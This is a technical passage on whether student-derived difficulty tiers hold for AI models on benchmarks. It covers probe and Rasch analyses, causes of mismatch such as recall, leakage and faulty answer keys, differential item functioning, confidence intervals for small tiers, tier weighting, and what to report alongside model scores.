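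Models' internal activity also provides evidence. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* used linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a question's difficulty from this activity after a model has processed the question. The researchers trained probes for 60 models on samples of 500 questions and tested them on other questions. For American mathematics contests, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty scores based on contestants' results. For programming contests, the best correlation was 0.81. For grade-school mathematics, where the difficulty scores came from AI models' results, the best correlation was only 0.58.

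The models' activity therefore contains a lot of information about which problems people find hard. This doesn't mean the models fail on those problems. A probe may partly detect the level of contest a problem comes from, and models can often solve problems from advanced contests.

The same study tracked a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, during reinforcement learning. As the model's test accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty became more accurate and the probe for model-based difficulty became less accurate. This is some evidence that labels based on people will remain useful for longer than labels based on models, although it comes mainly from one very small model.

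### Evidence that accuracy can stay flat

*From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (Tang, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, on questions from the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. The GRE's publisher labels the quantitative questions medium or hard, and the vocabulary questions have one, two or three blanks to fill in. As difficulty rose, the student testers' accuracy fell significantly, but the models' accuracy showed no clear decline.

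The study had only five student testers, and each had recently prepared for at least one of the exams. The number of blanks is also a feature of the question's format, not a pass rate. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that official levels will carry over to AI models, especially when there are only two or three levels.

Older models showed a similar result on the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. In *GAOKAO-EVAL*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested models released before the June 2024 exam, so the models couldn't have seen the questions in training. Fifty-four experienced examiners graded the written answers. The models got similar scores on the first and last questions of an exam, although the last one was much harder.

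Lei and colleagues then fitted a Rasch curve to the models' scores. They measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average score. The $R^2$ was −0.23, so the curve predicted the scores worse than the average would have. Questions of similar difficulty also got widely different scores.

The difficulty ratings combined human annotations with comparisons by language models, so this wasn't a test of student pass rates either. A poor Rasch fit is also weaker evidence than a low correlation, because the curve has a fixed steepness and can fit badly if the ratings are on the wrong scale, even when models score lower on harder questions. But Lei and colleagues also report low correlations between difficulty and score across subjects and models, which a change of scale would not fix.

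The fit improved to 0.10 when difficulty was measured by how much text OpenAI's o1 model generated while working out its answer, but even this model-based measure left most of the variation unexplained.

### Whether single items keep their order

The best evidence on the item-order test comes from Li and colleagues, who gave 21 models the questions from the four exams used in their own test of difficulty ratings. They treated the models as test-takers and fitted a Rasch model to the results to estimate how difficult each question was for them. The rank correlation between these estimates and student difficulty was only 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam, 0.39 on SAT mathematics, and 0.30 and 0.31 on the two verbal exams.

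For these models, a "hard" label based on student results was much less reliable than an "easy" one. Of the third of the medical questions that were hardest for students, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models. On SAT mathematics, the figure was 32.2%. In each exam, at most 1.3% of the questions in the easiest third were missed by more than half of the models.

The low correlation on the medical exam is partly a ceiling effect. Over 90% of the models correctly answered each of 75.6% of its questions, so the results barely show which of those questions are harder. Li and colleagues also say that machine difficulty matches student difficulty even less well than the models' own ratings do, but both correlations average 0.28 over the four exams.

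Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, report results for both tests. They gave 35 models 2,000 questions from DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. The difficulty labels follow a scale for contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, which language models can apply automatically. Across individual questions, the labels had a rank correlation of 0.34 with both machine difficulty and the share of models that failed.

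The models' average accuracy in each tier tracked difficulty less closely than an item correlation of 0.34 would suggest. The researchers found a rank correlation of −0.52 between difficulty and average accuracy, where a steady fall would give −1. Their figures match a ten-tier scale with 11 of the 45 pairs of tiers in the wrong order. Some tiers probably contain few questions, which would make their averages unreliable. A developer should therefore check how many questions each tier contains before drawing strong conclusions from a reversal.

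Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used public leaderboard results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six main datasets. They fitted a Rasch model to each dataset and compared the machine difficulties with features that people often use as signs of difficulty. The table gives the strongest positive correlations and some of the exceptions.

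| Dataset | Human-based measure | Rank correlation with machine difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest problems) | length of the answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | length of the question | 0.42 |
| MATH | number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MuSR (puzzles about long stories) | length of the answer | −0.13 |
| GPQA-Extended (graduate science) | length of the answer | −0.17 |
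| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | length of the answer | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were weaker than 0.3, including those for school grade and expert ratings. None of these measures is a student pass rate, and a long answer isn't necessarily a hard one, so the table is better evidence about these shortcuts than about student tiers. The MATH results also cover only the hardest of that dataset's five levels, so the correlation of −0.08 might have been higher with all five.

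Noise in the machine difficulties can't explain the weak correlations. When Kordi and colleagues used only a quarter of the models, the rankings correlated with the full results at 0.998 or more. When they sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by machine difficulty, two newer Qwen3 models from outside the pool did worse as the groups got harder. The items have a stable order of difficulty for models, but these human-based measures don't predict it well.

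Kordi and colleagues also trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one of the ten groups at a time and tested them on the others. The models improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the one they trained on. On BBH, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the hardest questions made it worse at easy ones. On GSM8K, the Qwen models' gains carried over moderately to other groups, but the Llama models' gains mostly did not.

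These groups are based on machine difficulty, so the experiment doesn't test student tiers. But its results mean a developer can't infer a model's accuracy on easy items from its accuracy on hard ones, so every tier needs its own test, particularly after training focused on hard material.

### Why student and machine difficulty differ

When the tiers fail one of the tests, the developer has to find out why. Some causes are real differences between students and models, while others are faults in the benchmark that would distort the results even if the tiers perfectly reflected how hard the questions are for students.

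Recall is probably the most common real difference between students and models. Few students have read about any particular specialist topic, but a language model may have seen it many times in training. One GPQA-Extended question labeled "post graduate" asks for a distinctive feature of High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering, a way of depositing thin films. The correct option mentions "short, intense plasma pulses", and the question was in the easiest tenth for models. However, a model that doesn't know the technique could still find the answer by connecting "impulse" with "pulses". The developer can test for a recall advantage by labeling each item as mainly recall or mainly reasoning, then comparing how models do on the two types at the same student pass rate. If models do much better on the recall items, the developer needs to analyze the tiers separately for each type.

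Time pressure makes some items harder for students but may not affect models at all. Inverting a 4-by-4 matrix by hand is routine but slow, so many students will fail it near the end of an exam, while a model that can run code will finish in moments. The developer can compare the pass rate of all students with that of those who attempted the item, as with the Peking University programming problems, or give the item to a similar class without a time limit. If the pass rate rises sharply, the original label partly measures speed.

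Leaked items may also flatten the drop in accuracy between tiers. A famous contest problem may be very hard for students who have never seen it, while its solution appears on dozens of websites that a model trained on. Hard problems may leak more than easy ones because people discuss them more. The best check is to write new items, measure their student pass rates, and compare the model's accuracy on old and new items from the same tier. A model that gets 90% of the old challenge items right and 60% of the new ones has probably seen some of the old ones.

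One pattern in Li and colleagues' results is worth checking this way. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023, answered 71.2% of the medical questions correctly but only 23.0% of the SAT mathematics questions. The much stronger o4-mini answered 78.0% of the medical questions correctly, a lower score than several small models achieved. Leaked questions could explain this, but so could a flaw in how the researchers presented or scored the questions.

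Wrong answer keys cause the opposite problem: they lower measured accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Suppose a model can answer 98% of the items in every tier, but the answer key is wrong for 1% of basic items and 20% of extreme items. The model's measured accuracy will be about 97% on basic items and 78% on extreme ones. The tiers would appear to pass the tier-average test because of the faulty keys.

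A third-grade science question in Kordi and colleagues' data may have a wrong answer key. It asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The obvious answer is that the ball speeds up, yet the question was in the hardest tenth for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B were marked wrong. It is hard to believe that models of that size don't know the answer, so the first thing to check is the key. When several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should work through the question again.

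Not every such item is faulty. The same two models missed a high-school statistics question about how many voters a pollster needs for a margin of error of 2.5%. The formula gives 1,536.6, so the pollster needs 1,537, but 1,536 is also an option. A model can do the statistics correctly and still miss the item by rounding down. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest tenth of their datasets and found no systematic mislabeling. In GSM8K, they identified five wrong labels, less than 4% of the group.

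Tiers can also differ in their mix of subjects. Suppose a model gets 90% of biology items and 60% of physics items right in every tier. If biology makes up 80% of the basic tier and 20% of the extreme tier, and physics the rest, the model will score 84% on basic items and 66% on extreme ones. The 18-point drop comes entirely from the mix of subjects. The developer can detect this by calculating the drop within each subject, or by giving the subjects equal weight in every tier.

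Question format can have an even larger effect. In Tang and colleagues' GRE results, students averaged 68.1% on questions asking which of two quantities is larger and 73.7% on questions where they had to enter a number. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5 scored 84.1% on the first format and 33.9% on the second. The paper's sample number-entry question asks how many gallons per minute flow into a tank that takes in 65 gallons in 10 minutes. GPT-5 should be able to answer questions like that, so the way the researchers extracted or graded its answers probably contributed to the low score. A tier containing mostly number-entry questions would look extremely hard for GPT-5 but not for students.

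A problem's wording can also affect whether a model solves it. One problem in *RIDE* describes a table tennis tournament with twice as many right-handed as left-handed players and asks for the total number of games. A reworded version has the same mathematics and answer, 36, but calls the numbers of right-handed and left-handed players $R$ and $L$ and states that $R = 2L$. Qwen2.5-72B solved the original but failed the reworded version, which most students would probably find no harder.

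Across similar rewrites, the models' accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.6% on easy questions and from 62.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. Ordinary rewording probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers trained their rewriting model to make questions harder for AI models. A developer can test two or three wordings of each item and average the results, so that the item's measured difficulty for AI models doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

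Finally, a model may be too accurate for its results to show a slope across tiers, like GPT-6 Astra on LeetCode problems. With 100 items per tier, a drop from 99% to 97% is only about one standard error, so the developer can't tell it from chance. A flat result like this doesn't show that student difficulty is irrelevant to the model, because the items are too easy to test that.

The developer should therefore count the model's errors before interpreting similar error rates across tiers. If a model missed only six of 500 items, those six errors can't reveal much about the tiers. The best remedy is to use harder items. Weaker models from the same family will also make more errors, but the conclusions will then apply to those models.

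The length of a model's reasoning is another possible measure, since it can vary even when every answer is correct. Lei and colleagues had some success with it, but Tang and colleagues found no significant difference in response time between right and wrong answers on the SAT and TOEFL. Reasoning length needs its own validation before anyone uses it in place of accuracy.

### Differential item functioning

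A model that gets an item right more often than students do may be stronger overall. To judge whether the item's tier also holds for models, the developer has to compare students and models of the same overall ability. If the item is still harder for one group, it shows differential item functioning. Testing organizations developed this analysis to find questions that are unfair to a group of people, but developers can also use it to compare students with AI models.

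One standard version is the Mantel–Haenszel method. The developer leaves out the item under study, scores the students and models on the rest of the test, and sorts them into bands by score. Within each band, the developer compares the odds that a model gets the item right with the odds that a student does. The table gives invented results for one item, with 300 students and 60 models.

| Score on the other items | Students who got it right | Models that got it right | Odds ratio |
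|---|---|---|---|
| under 60% | 20 of 100 | 10 of 20 | 4.0 |
| 60% to just under 80% | 40 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 4.5 |
| 80% or more | 70 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 3.9 |

In the lowest band, the models' odds are 10 to 10 and the students' are 20 to 80, which gives a ratio of 4. To combine the bands, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of models in band $k$ that got the item right and wrong, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the same numbers for students, and $N_k$ the total. The combined odds ratio is

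$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / N_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / N_k}.$$

The odds ratio here is 4.1, and its natural logarithm is 1.42, so the item is about 1.4 logits easier for models than for students with similar scores. Overall, 43% of the students passed it, which puts it in BoostQA's improvement tier. For models of the same ability, it behaves like an item that about 76% of students would pass, near the easy end of the standard tier.

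With only 60 models, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.1 logits. Even that range is too narrow if many of the models are closely related, because ten versions of one model trained on the same data don't provide ten independent results. The developer should include several model families and limit the number of models from each.

If about as many items in each tier favor models as favor students, their effects on the tier's average roughly cancel out. Models' average accuracy can then still fall from tier to tier, although the order of individual items is unreliable. If the items that favor models are concentrated in the extreme tier, that tier's average will be too high compared with the others. The developer should then look for a shared cause, such as recall questions or leaked items.

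Testing 1,000 benchmark items at the usual 5% level will flag about 50 by chance, so the developer should look for differences that are large as well as statistically significant. Items that favor one group also distort the scores used for matching. The usual remedy is to remove the flagged items from the matching score and rerun the analysis, which works only if most items favor neither group. Like a comparison of anchor items, this method can't detect a shift that all the items share, such as an advantage that models have on every question because they never get tired.

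The strongest models are the hardest to test this way. If a model gets 99% of the items right and the best student gets 85%, no student scores close enough to the model for a fair comparison. The developer can use older or smaller models whose scores overlap with the students', but an item that works the same way for students and a small model may still work differently for a frontier model. Testing the frontier model requires items hard enough to bring its score into the students' range.

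## Reporting a model's score by tier

The simplest report on a model has one row per tier. The table below shows invented results for a 500-item benchmark that uses BoostQA's cut points. The model answered each item once, and the students' column gives the average measured pass rate.

| Tier | Items | Students' average | Model's correct answers | Model's accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
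| basic | 200 | 90% | 190 | 95% | 91.0% to 97.3% |
| standard | 150 | 65% | 132 | 88% | 81.8% to 92.3% |
| improvement | 100 | 40% | 80 | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| challenge | 40 | 20% | 24 | 60% | 44.6% to 73.7% |
| extreme | 10 | 5% | 4 | 40% | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| all | 500 | 65% | 430 | 86% | 82.7% to 88.8% |

The extreme tier, which many readers will look at first, has an interval 52 points wide, compared with 6 points for the basic tier. The drop from 60% on challenge items to 40% on extreme ones is only slightly more than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100 extreme items and the same accuracy, the interval would narrow to 30.9–49.8%.

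### Intervals for small tiers

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula,

$$\frac{n\hat p+\tfrac12 z^2\pm z\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac14 z^2}}{n+z^2},$$

where $\hat p$ is the accuracy, $n$ is the number of items and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made an early case for reporting this kind of uncertainty, but the familiar method works badly for small tiers. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If the model had missed all ten extreme items, the familiar interval would run from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 27.8%.

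Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's formula or a Bayesian interval, and the two give almost the same result for the extreme tier here. They also argue for treating each part of a benchmark separately, so 500 items overall don't make up for having only ten in a tier.

Ten questions are also too few to rank a model reliably. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tried to place DeepSeek-R1 among six OpenAI models. They succeeded with 20 to 50 questions, but with ten or fewer, no rank for DeepSeek-R1 had a probability above 50%.

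An interval's width also depends on which questions the accuracy is meant to cover. A report from the American standards institute NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for how the score would vary with a different selection of questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

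The intervals in the table are for generalized accuracy. Asking the model each question several times narrows them, but only up to a point. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, split the variance of a score into two parts:

$$\frac{\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2}{nk}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the model's average chance of success, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that chance across items, and $k$ is the number of attempts per item. More attempts reduce only the first part. Suppose $\mu$ is 40% and $\sigma$ is 35 points in the extreme tier. Going from one attempt to ten cuts the standard error from 15.5 points to 11.6, but the developer needs more items to bring it below 11.1. For benchmark accuracy, only the first part matters, so ten attempts cut the standard error from 10.8 points to 3.4.

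### How the total depends on the mix of tiers

Suppose the developer fixes the shortage by adding 60 challenge items and 90 extreme items. Model A is the model from the first table, and a newer model B takes the enlarged version.

| Tier | Items in version 1 | Model A | Items in version 2 | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 200 | 95% | 200 | 97% |
| standard | 150 | 88% | 150 | 90% |
| improvement | 100 | 80% | 100 | 84% |
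| challenge | 40 | 60% | 100 | 66% |
| extreme | 10 | 40% | 100 | 48% |
| total score | 500 | 86.0% | 650 | 81.1% |

Model B scores higher in every tier, but its total is about five points lower because version 2 has more hard items. To make the totals comparable, the developer can choose a weight $w_t$ for each tier, with the weights adding up to 1, and calculate

$$S=\sum_t w_t\,a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the model's accuracy in tier $t$. With equal weights, model A scores 72.6% and model B scores 77.0%.

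The tiers can also be weighted by how much of the pass-rate scale they cover, instead of equally. Their widths are 20, 30, 20, 20 and 10 percentage points, which gives totals of 77.4% and 81.2%. Model A therefore has three different totals (86.0%, 72.6% and 77.4%) from the same 500 answers, so a total is hard to interpret unless the developer states how much each tier counts.

Reweighting also makes the total less precise. With equal weights, model A's standard error rises from about 1.5 points to 3.6, and the ten extreme items account for about three-quarters of the variance. Model B's lead of 4.4 points has a standard error of about 4.0, assuming the two scores are independent, so it is weak evidence that B is better. Comparing the models' answers on the 500 shared items would give a more precise result.

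Reweighting can't correct for differences within a tier. The new extreme items might have pass rates of 0.5%, while the old ones had 5%. Model B would then be tested on a harder extreme tier than model A was, and the developer should compare the two models only on the shared items.

### The general form of the argument

Sun and colleagues express this dependence on the mix as a formula. Instead of a tier, each item has a difficulty $z_i$ on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If $s(z)$ is a model's expected accuracy at difficulty $z$, its benchmark score is

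$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(z_i).$$

The evaluator also chooses a target mix of difficulties, for instance the mix that users will bring to the model. The mismatch $W$ is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match the target. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the gap between two models changes with difficulty. Then

$$|\text{gap on the benchmark}-\text{gap on the target mix}|\le L\,W.$$

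For MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the mismatch with an even spread of difficulty is 0.164. If the gap between two models changes by at most 20 points over the whole difficulty scale, their gap on MATH-500 can differ from their gap on an even spread by up to 0.164 × 20 = 3.3 points. A model that leads by more than 3.3 points on the even spread therefore can't trail on MATH-500. This bound doesn't account for sampling error.

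Sun and colleagues recommend aiming for an even spread of difficulty when nothing is known about where two models differ. They prove that only an even spread preserves the models' average gap wherever on the scale the gap occurs. Weighting five student tiers equally only roughly achieves this, because the tiers have unequal widths.

For most of their 25 benchmarks, the researchers estimated difficulties from up to 32 attempts per item by models with 1.7 to 397 billion parameters. For agent benchmarks, they used existing leaderboard results. The mismatch with an even spread of difficulties ranged from 0.036 to 0.178, and eight benchmarks had no items in a stretch of at least a tenth of the difficulty scale.

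Sun and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks rank models better when their items are spread more evenly across difficulties. They removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to even out the spread, and compared each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking from the other seven. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 when they removed items at random. But about 60% of the gain came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, whose correlation rose from 0.601 to 0.790, and three of the eight didn't improve.

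They also had a language model rewrite existing questions to fill the gaps in difficulty. In three tests on 30-question competition sets, they trained a model to improve near one of these gaps. The original sets never detected the improvement, while sets with one added question detected it every time. Most of the measured gain came from that question, so the experiment shows that a question at the right difficulty can reveal an improvement, but not how broad the improvement is.

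These difficulties come from AI models. The formula for the bound also works with student difficulty, but the sizes of the mismatches and gaps could be quite different.

### Why a 10% item doesn't identify the top 10%

When an item has a 10% pass rate, the students who solve it may not be the best 10%, because different students may solve different items. In this invented example, ten students take an exam that includes five hard items. The table lists the students from best to worst on the whole exam.

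| Student | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Hard items solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| B | – | – | right | – | – | 1 |
| C | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| D | – | right | – | – | – | 1 |
| E | – | – | – | right | – | 1 |
| F | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| G | – | – | – | – | right | 1 |
| H | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| I | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| J | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

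Every hard item has a pass rate of 10%, but the best student solved only one of them. Student G, who solved item 5, is in the bottom half. Solving one of these items therefore doesn't show that a model belongs in the top 10%. But a model that solves two of the five scores 40% and beats all ten students on this set.

If student A had solved all five items and nobody else had solved any, the pass rates would be the same, but a model that scored 40% would rank below student A. Pass rates for single items therefore can't determine a model's percentile.

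The second pattern fits the psychologist Louis Guttman's ideal scale, on which the number of items a person passes shows exactly which items they passed. *Stochastic Guttman Order*, a note on the idea's connection to the Rasch model, calls this ideal "unobtainable" in practice. In the Rasch model, stronger students are more likely to pass an item, but not certain to. If abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one logit, a little under a third of the students who pass an item that 10% of students pass are in the top tenth by ability.

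Students with high overall scores sometimes do worse on a question than students with low scores, so solving that question is not a sign of being a top student. *Assessing Student Ability to Select an Algorithmic Paradigm* (2026) found five such questions in the first version of a university test on choosing algorithms.

### Estimating how far a model is above the average student

Suppose an AI model solves 60% of the items that 5% of students pass. The logit of 60% is 0.41 and the logit of 5% is −2.94, so under the Rasch model the AI model is about 3.35 logits above the average student if all students have the same ability. If their abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, the gap is about 3.8 logits, and only about one student in 14,000 would reach that level. A developer who tested a few hundred students has no direct evidence about students that strong.

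The estimate also holds only if the student ability scale applies to the model, and the model's scores on other tiers can help test this. A model 3.35 logits above the average student should solve about 97% of the items that half of the students pass. If it solves only 85%, a single ability value can't describe its performance across tiers.

Model A fails this kind of check. The table compares the model's accuracy with the students' average in each tier, again on the assumption that the students are equally able.

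| Tier | Students | Model A | Model A's lead in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 90% | 95% | 0.75 |
| standard | 65% | 88% | 1.37 |
| improvement | 40% | 80% | 1.79 |
| challenge | 20% | 60% | 1.79 |
| extreme | 5% | 40% | 2.54 |

The extreme tier is too small to support firm conclusions, but model A's lead is also much larger on the challenge and improvement tiers than on the basic tier. This could be because the model makes careless mistakes on easy questions or was trained on some of the hard ones. A developer who calculated the model's ability from the hard tiers alone would overstate how reliably it answers basic questions.

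### Three statements and the data they need

| Statement | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| "The model solved 60% of challenge items." | tier labels, the model's answers and the number of items |
| "The model solved 60% of these items, and students solved 20%." | all of that, plus measured pass rates on the same items under comparable conditions |
| "The model did better than 95% of students." | the total scores of individual students from a defined group on the same set of items |

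A model's accuracy on each tier is the easiest claim to support. If the pass rates are estimates, "challenge" means only that a person or a model expected 10% to 30% of students to pass the question.

Comparing the model with students on the same questions can reveal failures that a tier average doesn't show. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) compared GPT-4 with students on university course problems. The model tended to do well where students did well, but its answers were wrong or mostly wrong on some problems where students had scored between 0.5 and 0.9 out of 1.

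Reporting a model's percentile requires a sample of students who represent the group it is being compared with. If a model beats 95 of 100 randomly chosen students, its true percentile could still be anywhere from about the 89th to the 98th. A claim of "human level" also needs a stated threshold score.

The choice of comparison group can change a percentile a lot. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this percentile roughly matched results from a February sitting, when most candidates were retaking the exam after failing in July. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, the 62nd among first-time candidates, and between the 45th and 48th among those who passed. The estimates for first-time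 and successful candidates assume that scores follow a bell curve.

Newly released national exams provide a better comparison group. *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), an article in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), reports a test of eight models on that year's Chinese college entrance exam. Claude Opus 4.8 and iFlytek's Spark X2 both scored 708 on the science track, which would put them among the top students in Guangdong province. The newspaper could compare the models' scores with students' actual results, but it assembled the questions from versions circulating online, and two teachers, not the official examiners, graded the written answers.

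### What to report with the scores

The model's settings can matter as much as the students' conditions. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) describes a reporter's test on South Korea's college entrance exam. A paid version of Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions correctly, while free ChatGPT answered 32 of the 46 mathematics questions correctly. Settings, timing and tool use differed, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models.

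A model's score on the same questions can change with the number of attempts and how the developer combines them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions arranged in families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. For BoostQA, Zhang and colleagues averaged ten trials, each with a different set of five example questions in the prompt.

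According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for transparent AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge". For student tiers, a developer should publish the following alongside the item counts, accuracies and intervals:

- The reference group and its test conditions.
- The source of each item's pass rate, with the number of students if it was measured.
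- The cut points, and any correction for guessing.
- The date of the pass rates and the version of the tier labels.
- The exact model version, prompt, reasoning setting and tools.
- The number of attempts per item, and whether the score is their average, the best one or the share of items on which every attempt succeeded.
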